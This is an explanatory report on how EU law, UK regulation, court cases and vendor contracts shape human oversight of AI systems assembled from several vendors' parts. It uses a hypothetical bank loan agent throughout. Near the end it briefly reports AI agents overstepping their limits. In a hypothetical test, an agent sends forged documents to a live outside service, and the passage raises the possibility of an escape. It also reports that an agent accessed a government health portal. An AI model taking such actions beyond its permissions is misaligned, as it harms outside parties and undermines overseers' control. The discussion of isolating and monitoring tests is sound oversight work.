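In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines that would stop a company from avoiding this category by splitting its system up. The bank, for example, could not avoid it by describing the parts as a payslip reader, a note-taker and an identity check, none of which decides anything. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft treats several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. It does the same for agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. A's model, B's platform, C's score and D's check would therefore count as a single high-risk system, and D's false mismatches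 would be among the risks the bank has to control.

Adding a loan officer wouldn't change the classification. Under the draft, as quoted by Data Protection Report (2026), a law-firm blog, human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", because a reviewer doesn't change what the system is for. The Act exempts some systems with a minor role, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or do preparatory work for an assessment. The draft includes some CV-reading software in this group, and a payslip reader sold on its own might qualify too. The bank's agent would not, because the exemption never covers profiling, which includes predicting whether a particular person will repay a loan.

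The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) could also make B a provider of a high-risk system. Under the draft, a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. A ban on lending decisions in B's terms of service would not be enough to exclude that use if B's advertisements showed a bank assessing loans on the platform.

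These guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission has no formal timetable for adopting a final version. In May the Commission was still preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which covers responsibilities along the supply chain. It is unclear whether the Commission had published either document by late November 2026.

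### Postponed to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the standards, guidance and national authorities that companies needed weren't ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those used in lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

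The rules may not apply to the bank's system even in December 2027, because they apply to a system already in service on that date only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The Act's preamble equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", roughly one that the provider hadn't planned for and that affects the system's compliance or purpose.

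Because the bank relies on five vendors, it may not control when the rules start to apply to its system. If vendor A retires its model in 2028 and the replacement weighs credit scores differently, an authority could decide that the system's design has changed significantly, and the bank would then have to meet every requirement. The bank would be safer preparing as though the rules will apply.

### What the system must let overseers do

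As adopted in 2024, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. A provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The article lists five things that overseers must be able to do, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate".

| What overseers must be able to do | At the bank | What could prevent it |
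|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice anomalies | An officer knows which payslips the model tends to misread | A replaces the model without notice |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Officers know they may trust recommendations too readily | B's screen shows the recommendation before any of the evidence |
| Interpret the output correctly | An officer knows what a score of zero means | Neither C nor B has explained it |
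| Decide not to use an output, or override or reverse it | An officer changes a refusal to an approval | B's platform has already emailed the refusal |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | An engineer halts the agent without leaving payments half finished | D's agent keeps working and returns results later |

This list covers much of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access. It is weaker on automation bias because overseers only have to stay aware of it, and awareness alone does little to prevent it.

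Article 14 also gives few numbers. It sets a minimum number of reviewers only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The provider of a loan system has to decide for itself how many reviewers are appropriate and how long they need.

### Instructions for use

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions with a high-risk system. They must cover its purpose, its tested accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, and the information deployers need to interpret the output. Where appropriate, they must also report how well the system performs for particular groups of people. The instructions must also describe the oversight measures, any changes the provider has planned, and how to collect and read the logs.

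Since the bank is both provider and deployer, its engineers would write these instructions for its own loan officers. The engineers could explain things the officers may never have heard, such as that B's platform enters a zero when a score arrives late, but only if they know these things themselves.

Software that scores people's credit is high-risk even when C sells it separately, so if C uses an AI system rather than a simple fixed formula, C is a provider with its own duties and the bank is its deployer. C would then have to explain what its zero means and might have to report how accurate its scores are for newcomers to the country. This would have helped with the newcomers whom the agent refused for having no record, but not with the nurse, whose false zero came from B's software.

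### The deployer's staff

Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. If the bank has thirteen officers but has bought only three "supervisor" licences, the other ten officers can't override anything, and it would be hard to argue that they have the necessary authority.

The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, but these may not include B's. For banks, following the governance rules in EU financial law counts as fulfilling the duty to monitor.

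Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and sets no limit on workload. An officer with four hundred files a day could have the same training certificate and formal authority as one with forty. A regulator could argue that the officer with four hundred lacks the necessary support, but the Article gives no figure to compare that workload with.

Lawmakers have loosened the training duty for staff in general. The European Union's amending regulation requires companies to take measures to support "AI literacy", but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A general course on AI would therefore be enough for the bank's marketing team, but not for the officers who oversee the agent.

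### When a user becomes a provider

A company can become a provider under Article 25 without having developed anything. According to the European Commission, this happens when a company puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

A change of purpose is probably the easiest change to make by accident. If staff at a small lender paste payslips into a general AI office assistant and ask whether to approve a loan, the lender may have become the provider of a high-risk system. Data Protection Report recommends that companies prevent this with internal policies and, ideally, technical controls. It also warns that a company can become the provider of such a system by creating an agent for a high-risk purpose, which is close to what the bank did on B's platform.

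The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but Article 25(2) requires it to cooperate with the new provider. It must share the necessary information and give the technical access and help that the new provider can reasonably expect. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. B could therefore avoid the duty by clearly and consistently banning the use of its system for lending. A bank that ignored the ban would take on all of a provider's duties and have no right to B's help under this rule.

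### What component vendors owe

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each company that supplies an AI system, tool, service, component or process used in it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. For the bank, that could include the reason for each of D's rejections and a way to stop one function on B's platform. Vendors of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

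The European Union has since made breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) punishable by fines. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

It will be difficult to decide how much help is necessary. D might offer a manual and a monthly error rate, while the bank wants to know why D rejected each applicant. Both could claim to be following the Article. The Commission's planned guidelines may settle some of these disputes, and its AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms. But A can still decline to do business with a small bank that asks for a special agreement.

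### Model documentation

A's main duties come from Article 53, which covers providers of general-purpose AI models. A must keep documentation for companies that build the model into their own systems. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limits, and enable them to comply with their own duties. The minimum contents are fairly basic and include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, the formats and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and some information about its training data. They don't include an error rate for payslips, which A may never have measured.

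Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a law firm's summary, notes that the 2026 postponement did not affect duties that already applied to general-purpose models. Articles 13, 14, 25 and 26 are all in the postponed part of the Act. Until December 2027, vendor A is therefore the only one of the five with a duty under the Act to document its component for the bank.

The table shows how the roles would probably fall once all the rules apply.

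| Company | Probable role | Main duties relevant to oversight |
|---|---|---|
| A (model) | Provider of a general-purpose model | Documentation under Article 53; help agreed in writing under Article 25(4) |
| B (agent platform) | Component vendor; also a high-risk provider if it markets the platform for lending or for everything | Help under Article 25(4); Articles 13 and 14 if it is a high-risk provider |
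| C (credit score) | High-risk provider, if its score comes from an AI system | Instructions under Article 13; oversight functions under Article 14; help under Article 25(4) |
| D (identity check) | Component vendor | Help under Article 25(4) |
| E (hosting) | Component vendor, if hosting counts as a service used in the system | Help under Article 25(4) |
| Bank | Provider and deployer of the whole system | Articles 13, 14 and 26 |

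Different authorities would enforce these duties. In the European Union, the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise a bank that builds its system on another company's model. If the bank's officers can't interpret a recommendation because the documentation from the model's vendor is poor, the national authority can question the bank, but only the Commission can pursue the vendor. The bank can also complain to the Commission about the vendor.

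### A draft standard for human oversight

Article 14 doesn't give engineers enough detail to build a review screen. Technical standards are supposed to provide it. Once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. The standard for human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft, so following it does not yet create that presumption. Germany's standards body, DIN, published the English text of the CEN-CENELEC draft on 7 August 2026, and the public could comment until 7 October.

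The CEN-CENELEC draft divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has clauses on the time available to react and on cases where it is technically impossible for people to intervene in real time. Both apply at the bank, where an officer has 10 minutes to stop a payment but a passport scan reaches D within seconds. Other clauses cover overload, training material, and functions that let people disregard, override or reverse an output or bring the system to a safe state.

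The draft also has a clause on testing for automation bias. If the final standard requires such tests, it will go further than Article 14, which mentions only awareness of the bias. Another clause limits the residual risk associated with oversight measures that deployers carry out. This suggests that a provider could not leave a serious danger in its product and rely on the customer's staff to catch it. That limit could help a bank that buys a finished loan system more than additional instructions would.

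### Assessing the effect on applicants' rights

Before using its system, the bank will also have to assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights. Article 27 requires this of public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's credit or price their life and health insurance. The assessment must identify who might be harmed and how, describe how humans will oversee the system, and set out what the organization will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

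In November 2026, the Commission published a draft template for the assessment that Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires of some deployers. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the template follows the structure of Article 27, and that an accompanying notice explains which deployers it covers and how their assessment relates to the provider's duties. The Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027. Once the template is final, deployers must use it and send the results to the authority that supervises them. The duty applies from 2 December 2027, and deployers must update the assessment if relevant facts change during use.

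This may be the bank's first document to describe how all five vendors' components are overseen. To fill it in honestly, someone has to find out whether D's check rejects people with two surnames more often than others, and who can correct it. But a deployer could instead write only "a trained officer reviews every recommendation." Article 27 requires a description of the oversight, and that description would be accurate even if officers caught almost none of the errors.

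### When the vendor's score is the decision

The GDPR already applies, and it can make a vendor responsible for a decision that the vendor's customer believes was its own. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

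The EU Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023. It held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

The Court treated the score as a decision mainly because applicants would otherwise have had no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, the company that knew how the score was calculated. If only the lender had been treated as making a decision, applicants could have asked only the lender to explain the logic behind it, and the lender generally wouldn't have known how SCHUFA reached the score.

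In a later case about an Austrian credit agency (C-203/22), the Court held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

The Court didn't set a percentage for "draws strongly", so the bank would have to measure how much its decisions depend on C. Suppose 500 applicants a month have a low score and the bank refuses 490 of them. Many of those applicants may also have low incomes or large debts, so the refusal rate alone doesn't show that the scores caused the refusals. The engineers could replace the 500 low scores with average ones and run the files again. If 400 recommendations change to approval, and officers normally accept the recommendations, C's score determines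 the outcome in most of those cases. If only 50 change, most of the outcomes depend on the other documents.

If the score counts as an automated decision, C needs one of the exceptions in Article 22, and it usually has no contract with the applicants to rely on. C's compliance can therefore depend on how carefully the bank's loan officers read their files, so C has good reason to ask the bank how it uses the score.

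### Mobley v. Workday

An American court is considering a similar question about hiring. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, claiming that its software had screened him out of jobs because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. He had applied to many employers that used Workday's platform. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) notes that the case targets the software company, whereas most employment discrimination suits target employers.

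Workday's defence depends on human oversight. A spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* said that Workday's tools don't make hiring decisions and that "our customers maintain full control of their hiring process". In 2024 Judge Rita Lin nevertheless let the case continue, though she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. She rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, but accepted that it could count as the employers' agent, and so as an employer under anti-discrimination law, if they had delegated rejecting candidates to its software.

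In the latest reported ruling, on 22 June 2026, the judge again refused to dismiss most of the case. She allowed claims under California law and the federal disability law to proceed but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday had argued that California law shouldn't cover applicants and jobs outside the state. According to the law firm Duane Morris's podcast, *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the plaintiffs answered that the scoring and rejections came from Workday's operations in California, and the judge found that sufficient at this stage. She has not ruled on whether Workday discriminated against anyone.

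In both cases the vendor claimed that its customers make the decisions, and neither court treated that claim as decisive. In SCHUFA, responsibility depended on how strongly the lender relied on the score. In Mobley, it depends on whether employers delegated part of the hiring to the software. The case for holding the vendor responsible would be weaker if the customer's staff read every application and often disagreed with the software. A vendor that promises human oversight therefore has an interest in whether its customers provide it, and C should not assume that a loan officer's signature protects C.

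### The British regulator's examples

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, applies its existing rules to AI instead. On 19 October 2026 it published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision, its contacts with industry and its programmes for testing AI. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), the collection contains 20 short case studies and also covers tools that come from another company or form part of a larger system.

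The FCA expects oversight to be meaningful and not a box-ticking exercise, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. Good practice includes continuous monitoring, trained overseers and clear routes for escalating problems. Some firms introduced AI tools before setting this up, so when risks emerged, staff had no clear way to challenge or escalate a decision. Adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. A British version of the bank would be in this position if its officers noticed D's rejections but nobody had decided who should contact D.

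Vendors get much less attention in the UK FCA's guidance than in the AI Act. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) summarises the FCA as saying that firms can't outsource responsibility to technology vendors. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to map their exposure to AI through service providers and be able to explain who oversees each model day to day and who is ultimately accountable.

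Mondaq also suggests that a firm with limited automation and extensive human involvement may be able to treat its use of AI as relatively low risk. Under the Commission's draft, by contrast, a loan officer's involvement would not affect whether a system is high-risk. The British approach gives banks a reason to keep people involved, which is sensible if those people catch errors. Otherwise, a bank may apply lighter controls because of a safeguard that isn't working.

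### Whether deployers have the means

The main objection to the AI Act is that it assigns oversight to companies that lack the means to do it. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, complains that although the Act requires a competent overseer with authority, "nobody says who exactly the person is" or how to do the job. A loan officer can't inspect A's model, repair D's matching rule or look up the entries behind C's score. If the law still expects that officer to control the system, it could create another moral crumple zone.

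The EU AI Act requires vendors to support deployers' oversight. Article 14 requires the provider to build a system that people can oversee, Article 13 requires the provider to explain it, and Article 25 requires component vendors to help the provider. These duties protect a bank that buys a finished loan system. The provider can't sell the bank a system that loan officers can't override and then blame the officers, and if the bank follows poor instructions, it can blame whoever wrote them.

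The reply is much weaker for a bank that assembled its own system. As the provider, it owes the duties in Articles 13 and 14 to itself. It can demand instructions from C, but for B, D and E it depends mostly on written agreements whose terms it has to negotiate. The bank chose to build the system, so it seems fair that it answers for how the parts fit together. But it may not have realised that configuring an agent on B's platform would make it a provider.

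How much the vendors' duties would help also depends on details that the Act leaves open. Article 13 requires C to provide information for interpreting its output, but it is unclear whether that means a general explanation of the scale or the entries behind each applicant's score. In the earlier example, officers caught 45 of the 50 errors from misread payslips each month, but only 15 of the 50 from outdated entries behind C's score. If C had to show those entries, officers might catch 35 instead of 15, raising the monthly total from 60 to 80.

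Vendors can't supply some of what overseers need. C can send perfect records to an officer who has no time to read them, and B can provide an override button that a manager discourages people from using. Article 26 makes the bank responsible for overseers' competence, authority and support, which seems right because only the bank can hire more officers or change their targets. McClune's complaint is fairer here, since the Act doesn't specify how much support is enough.

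For now, the bank can't use most of these provisions. Until December 2027, B, D and E have no duty under Article 25 to help it, and C has none under Article 13. Apart from data-protection law and A's documentation, the bank can insist only on what its vendors have agreed to by contract.

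## Contracts, change notices and incident reports between organisations

A contract can give the bank's overseers much of what the AI Act doesn't yet require. Suppose the bank gets A's model through B, so the bank has a contract with B, and B has one with A. A then retunes the model, and the agent starts refusing seasonal workers. Whether the bank can expect a warning, the old version or any records depends on its contract with B and on B's contract with A, which B probably signed before the bank became a customer.

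### Seven terms that make intervention possible

| Term in the bank's contract with B | Oversight failure it prevents | What happens if B can't get the same term from A |
|---|---|---|
| Access to logs | The engineer can't find out why the agent refused someone | B saves everything it sends to A and receives back, and shares that |
| Change notice | Officers keep looking for mistakes the old version made | B passes on whatever notice it gets and runs the bank's test set often |
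| Version retention | The bank has to use a new version before testing it, and can't go back | B tests a substitute model in advance, or the work returns to officers |
| Audit | The bank has to believe a vendor's description of its own safeguards | B hands over A's certificates and independent audit reports |
| Help during an incident | An investigation stops at the edge of one company | B explains its own part, and the cause inside A may stay unknown |
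| Right to suspend | Staff see a fault but would break the contract by halting the agent | Little changes, because B can stop sending the bank's files to A |
| Exit | The bank keeps a system it can't oversee because leaving would halt its lending | B returns its own records, but A may keep copies of applicants' data |

The bank's lawyers may underestimate how much it needs the right to suspend the agent. If B charges for a minimum number of applications a month, an engineer who pauses the agent on weak evidence leaves the bank bearing the cost of the pause and also paying B for applications the agent did not process. The contract should let the bank switch off a function for a suspected fault without penalty, even if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. It should also limit B's right to suspend the bank's service, since a stop imposed by a vendor can be as disruptive as a fault.

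Notice periods get shorter as they pass down the chain. If A gives B 30 days' notice of a new version and B takes 10 days to tell its customers, the bank has 20 days left. If it needs 5 days to run its tests, 10 to adjust its prompts and 10 to brief the officers, it will finish 5 days late. B's contract should therefore require it to forward A's notices within a day.

Fault reports get delayed in the same way. If a fault starts with a supplier of C's supplier, and each company has 72 hours to tell its own customer, the bank could hear about it nine days after the first company noticed. In that time it would have processed about 3,000 applications. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Governing Supply Chains for AI Systems* proposes a stricter test, that managers should be able to show what changed, whom it affected and which controls worked within one business day of a significant incident or a change by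 a supplier. It also advises agreeing beforehand on what counts as an emergency change. Otherwise, a vendor could avoid giving notice by calling every change urgent.

The contract should define incidents to include wrong outputs, missing inputs and actions outside the agent's permissions, as well as security breaches. Legal 500's *Managing AI After Approval* (2026) points out that an unauthorised transaction or a discriminatory result is not necessarily a reportable data breach. The nurse's false zero leaked no data, so a clause covering only security breaches would not have required B to report it.

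### The EU's model clauses

The bank can base these terms on the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a template for public bodies that buy AI systems. The clauses are non-binding, as Inside Privacy's *EU’s Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* notes, but IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* reports that private companies are also beginning to use them as a reference.

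The clauses turn the AI Act's requirements for human oversight, including overrides and a safe stop, into promises by the supplier. If the customer asks, the supplier has to test the system in the customer's environment. The bank's environment would include B's three-second deadline and E's slow connection, which a demonstration on B's servers might never reveal.

The audit clause is the most detailed. The customer can audit once a year, and again after any substantial modification. The supplier must provide information, make staff available for interviews and open its premises. If the auditor finds defects, the customer sets a reasonable deadline for repairs, and a supplier that misses it is in default. The customer pays the auditor, and also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its costs unless the audit shows that the supplier broke the clauses. This arrangement seems a fair way to discourage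 pointless audits and careless suppliers.

The terms on logs are weaker. The system must record events, and the supplier must keep the logs it controls and hand them over when the contract ends, but real-time access is optional. A bank that left out this option might have to wait until the contract ended to get the logs it needed to answer the nurse. It could invoke the general right to information about compliance, but B might argue that one applicant's log isn't evidence of compliance.

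The clauses also provide little warning of changes. The supplier must describe the changes it has already planned and update its documents at least with every "substantial modification", a term taken from the AI Act. A retuning that affects only seasonal workers might not count as substantial. The clauses set no period of advance notice and do not require the supplier to keep an old version available. If the supplier has reason to think the system no longer complies, it must correct the fault immediately and inform the customer. The template is a schedule to a larger agreement, so the bank would have to put suspension, termination and notice periods in the main contract.

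The Commission's template makes one supplier responsible for the whole system. B would have to describe the third-party models it uses and their licences, but it could not excuse a failure by blaming A. This suits the bank, if B will sign. An optional clause on explaining individual decisions extends to source code and training data, which B doesn't have for A's model. The bank would do better to ask for the inputs, outputs and settings behind a disputed decision, since B can supply these.

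### DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has also set binding rules for financial firms' contracts with technology suppliers since January 2025. The European Union's *Article 30 Key contractual provisions* (2022) requires the parties to clearly allocate their rights and duties in one written document that includes the service levels. The contract must also state whether the supplier may subcontract services that support a critical or important function, according to Advisera's *Article 30*. Assessing loans is probably such a function for a bank.

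Every contract must require the supplier to help during a technology incident connected with its service, either free or at a price agreed in advance. Contracts for critical or important functions must also require the supplier to report developments that could materially affect its ability to meet the agreed service levels, and to allow access, inspection and audit. These contracts must provide for an exit with an adequate transition period. AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, adds that the bank's exit strategy must consider a decline in quality as well as a disruption or an early termination.

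DORA is mainly about keeping services running securely. If B's service levels measure only uptime, a retuned model that answers promptly meets them even if it refuses many seasonal workers. But the bank can choose to measure accuracy too, for example with a contractual target of 185 correct recommendations on its fixed set of 200 difficult applications. B would then have to report any new model version that could push the result below 185. This is probably the bank's best use of DORA, and it is less of a burden on B than a promise about every decision.

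The EU also has detailed standards on subcontracting. In the preamble, which Grace GRC reproduces, lawmakers acknowledge that financial services often depend on a complex chain of subcontractors. The standards require B to warn the bank before a material change to its subcontracting for a critical function, and the bank can object. Replacing A with another model provider would presumably count as a material change. If A only retunes its model, B's subcontracting hasn't changed, so the bank still needs its own clause on model versions.

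DORA makes the bank responsible for obtaining these terms. If B can't get audit rights from A, the bank has to find another arrangement or keep the component out of critical work. Some suppliers may want payment for agreeing. *Contractual agreement with ICT service providers* (2025) records that ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, rejected a question about whether suppliers may charge firms "merely for signing" DORA terms.

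### Why vendors refuse, and what customers reply

Like many companies, B is in the awkward position of depending on another company's model. Even Apple announced in January 2026 that its next models would be based on Google's. Apple can presumably negotiate its own terms, but B buys access to A's model on the terms A offers everyone.

Mondaq describes agent vendors' objections. The vendors can't predict when a model provider will retune, restrict or retire a model, and often learn of it at the same time as everyone else. They played no part in building the model, can't see its training data and can't test every possible output. Above all, a promise to the customer exposes them to losses they can't recover from the model provider.

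Customers reply that the vendor chose the model, has a contract with its provider and charges for the combined service. The customer has no contract with the model provider and can't make the provider do anything. A vendor that can't pass on a risk can include it in the price or ask for a narrow exception, but a general disclaimer leaves the whole risk with the customer.

They also point out that the same argument arose when cloud computing was new. Software companies compared a failure at a large cloud provider to a power cut and tried to exclude it from their service levels. Some offered customers only as much compensation as they recovered from the cloud provider. Customers objected, and the industry gradually settled on shared responsibility. Vendors built in redundancy and recovery plans, bought insurance or raised prices. In the meantime, companies often limited their use of the cloud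 to work that suited the available controls.

The comparison with cloud services supports the customers on who should answer for an outage, but less so on who should answer for wrong decisions. A second data centre can replace a failed one and give the same result, whereas a second model may treat seasonal workers differently. Cloud failures also tend to be obvious, but a retuned model can stay online and make worse decisions for months. B therefore has a better reason to refuse to guarantee A's behaviour than a software company had to refuse to guarantee uptime. The bank also has a better reason to demand protection, because it is buying those decisions.

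A workable compromise is for each company to promise what it controls. B can promise that the agent will stay within its permissions, follow the agreed workflow and meet measured targets, but not that every recommendation will be right. After a model change, the bank could reduce the agent's authority until it has approved the new version. If the new version misses the targets, the bank could end the contract and receive a refund and help moving the work. For especially important matters, such as deleting applicants' data, the bank can seek direct rights against A, though A may decline to negotiate.

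Audits are harder to arrange. Loeb & Loeb's *Key Considerations for Multi-Vendor AI Solutions* notes that a customer's audit rights often don't extend to the companies that provide the models. It suggests that the vendor should at least make good-faith efforts to enforce its own audit rights, or pass on the reports and attestations it receives. These documents may show that A protects its servers well, but are unlikely to show how often its model misreads payslips. The bank would still have to measure that itself.

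### Anthropic and the US defence department

Contracts can restrict customers as well as vendors, and one restriction on a customer led to two court rulings in 2026. The US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models through other companies' platforms. The usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The ban on autonomous warfare in effect made human involvement a condition of using the models for lethal attacks.

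According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allowed forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another vendor.

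Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth saw the restrictions as interference. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, he called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Three days later, after Anthropic refused his final demand, he publicly accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He ordered officials to designate the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products.

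A department memo then argued that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during an operation, and that the company had asked for an approval role in operational decisions. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote the memo, later said the second claim referred to a December 2025 meeting where Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for any exception to the two limits. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

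On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin, who is also hearing the Workday case, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism and had denied it a proper hearing beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, which covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary. She added that the department was free to choose another vendor.

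On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached a different result under another statute. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges upheld the department's exclusion of Claude from its supply chain. They held that training restrictions into a model counts as "manipulating" it and that the statute doesn't require a bad motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that Congress meant to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries,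 not to target an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

The dispute isn't over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse argued that the court would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

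The case also shows how much control a customer can have over a model it didn't build. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it, or see the department's prompts. A deployed model stayed the same until the department replaced it, and the department and its cloud providers tested each new model before approving it for use. The loan bank would want similar terms for A's model.

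The department still depended on Anthropic to train the next version. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government dropped its claim about manipulation after deployment, and that the appeals court considered Anthropic's role in training and possible updates sufficient. Keeping a version protects a customer from unwanted changes, but the customer must still accept the vendor's choices when it eventually needs a newer model.

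### Whether a vendor should require human control

A vendor can easily put such a requirement in a contract, but enforcing it is much harder. Anthropic's limits on the department were purely contractual, and it could not directly see how the department used its models. Similarly, if A's terms required a person at the bank to review every refusal, the agent would send A the same text whether or not the officer read the file. A could train its model to refuse all lending questions, but that would end the use instead of putting a person in charge of it.

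B could do more because it runs the review screen. It could make approval compulsory by removing the setting that turns it off, but it would still only know that somebody had clicked. Vendors are therefore better at banning a use than at ensuring that people control it properly.

A vendor still has good reasons to set limits. It may know from its own tests that a model is unreliable at a task, and the people who would suffer from a mistake have no say in the contract. If it sells the model for that task anyway, it shares some responsibility for the result. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former national security officials warned the appeals court that its ruling could discourage safeguards. They wrote that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the department dislikes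 leads to such a designation.

The department's objection is also serious. Voters can remove a government that misuses its weapons, but not a vendor's board. A restriction can also be dangerous if it causes a system to fail when soldiers depend on it, and the appeals court's majority accepted that the department could reasonably worry about this. The same objection applies on a smaller scale at the bank, which knows more about lending than A does and answers to its own regulator.

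A vendor seems justified in refusing a narrow set of uses if it tells customers before they sign, can explain why the model isn't suited to those uses, and lets customers leave. But customers should not need its approval for individual decisions. A bank officer with 10 minutes to stop a payment can't wait for A's support desk to approve an exception. The case for restricting uses is weaker if the vendor can tighten the restrictions after the customer has come to depend on the model, or if no comparable vendor exists. Whatever the vendor restricts, the customer still has to decide how much human control its own use requires.

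### When an outside firm runs the test

Companies also hire outside firms to test AI models, and a test can cause an incident. In 2026, test incidents at Meta and Google involved the evaluation firm Irregular, and Anthropic had misconfigured evaluations. Someone has to isolate these tests from real systems and monitor them, but when two companies are involved, each may assume the other is doing so.

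Suppose the bank hires a firm to test the loan agent with forged passports. The firm believes the bank has disconnected D, while the bank believes the firm's test environment has no outside connections. The agent sends the forgeries to D, which treats them as real fraud attempts. The firm records only the agent's final answers and the bank isn't watching, so neither learns of the mistake until D complains.

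The contract for the test should make one company responsible for isolation and have the other check it before the test starts, for example by confirming that a harmless request to an outside address fails. It should also name a person who watches the test and can halt it without asking anyone. Each company should have to tell the other about a suspected escape within hours. The companies should agree on who informs outsiders like D, because otherwise both may wait for the investigation to finish.

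### People outside the contracts

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received a report of the incident on 10 September, at least 72 days later. A customer could have negotiated a clause requiring notice within three days, but the Australian government was outside the chain of contracts and had no contractual right to be told.

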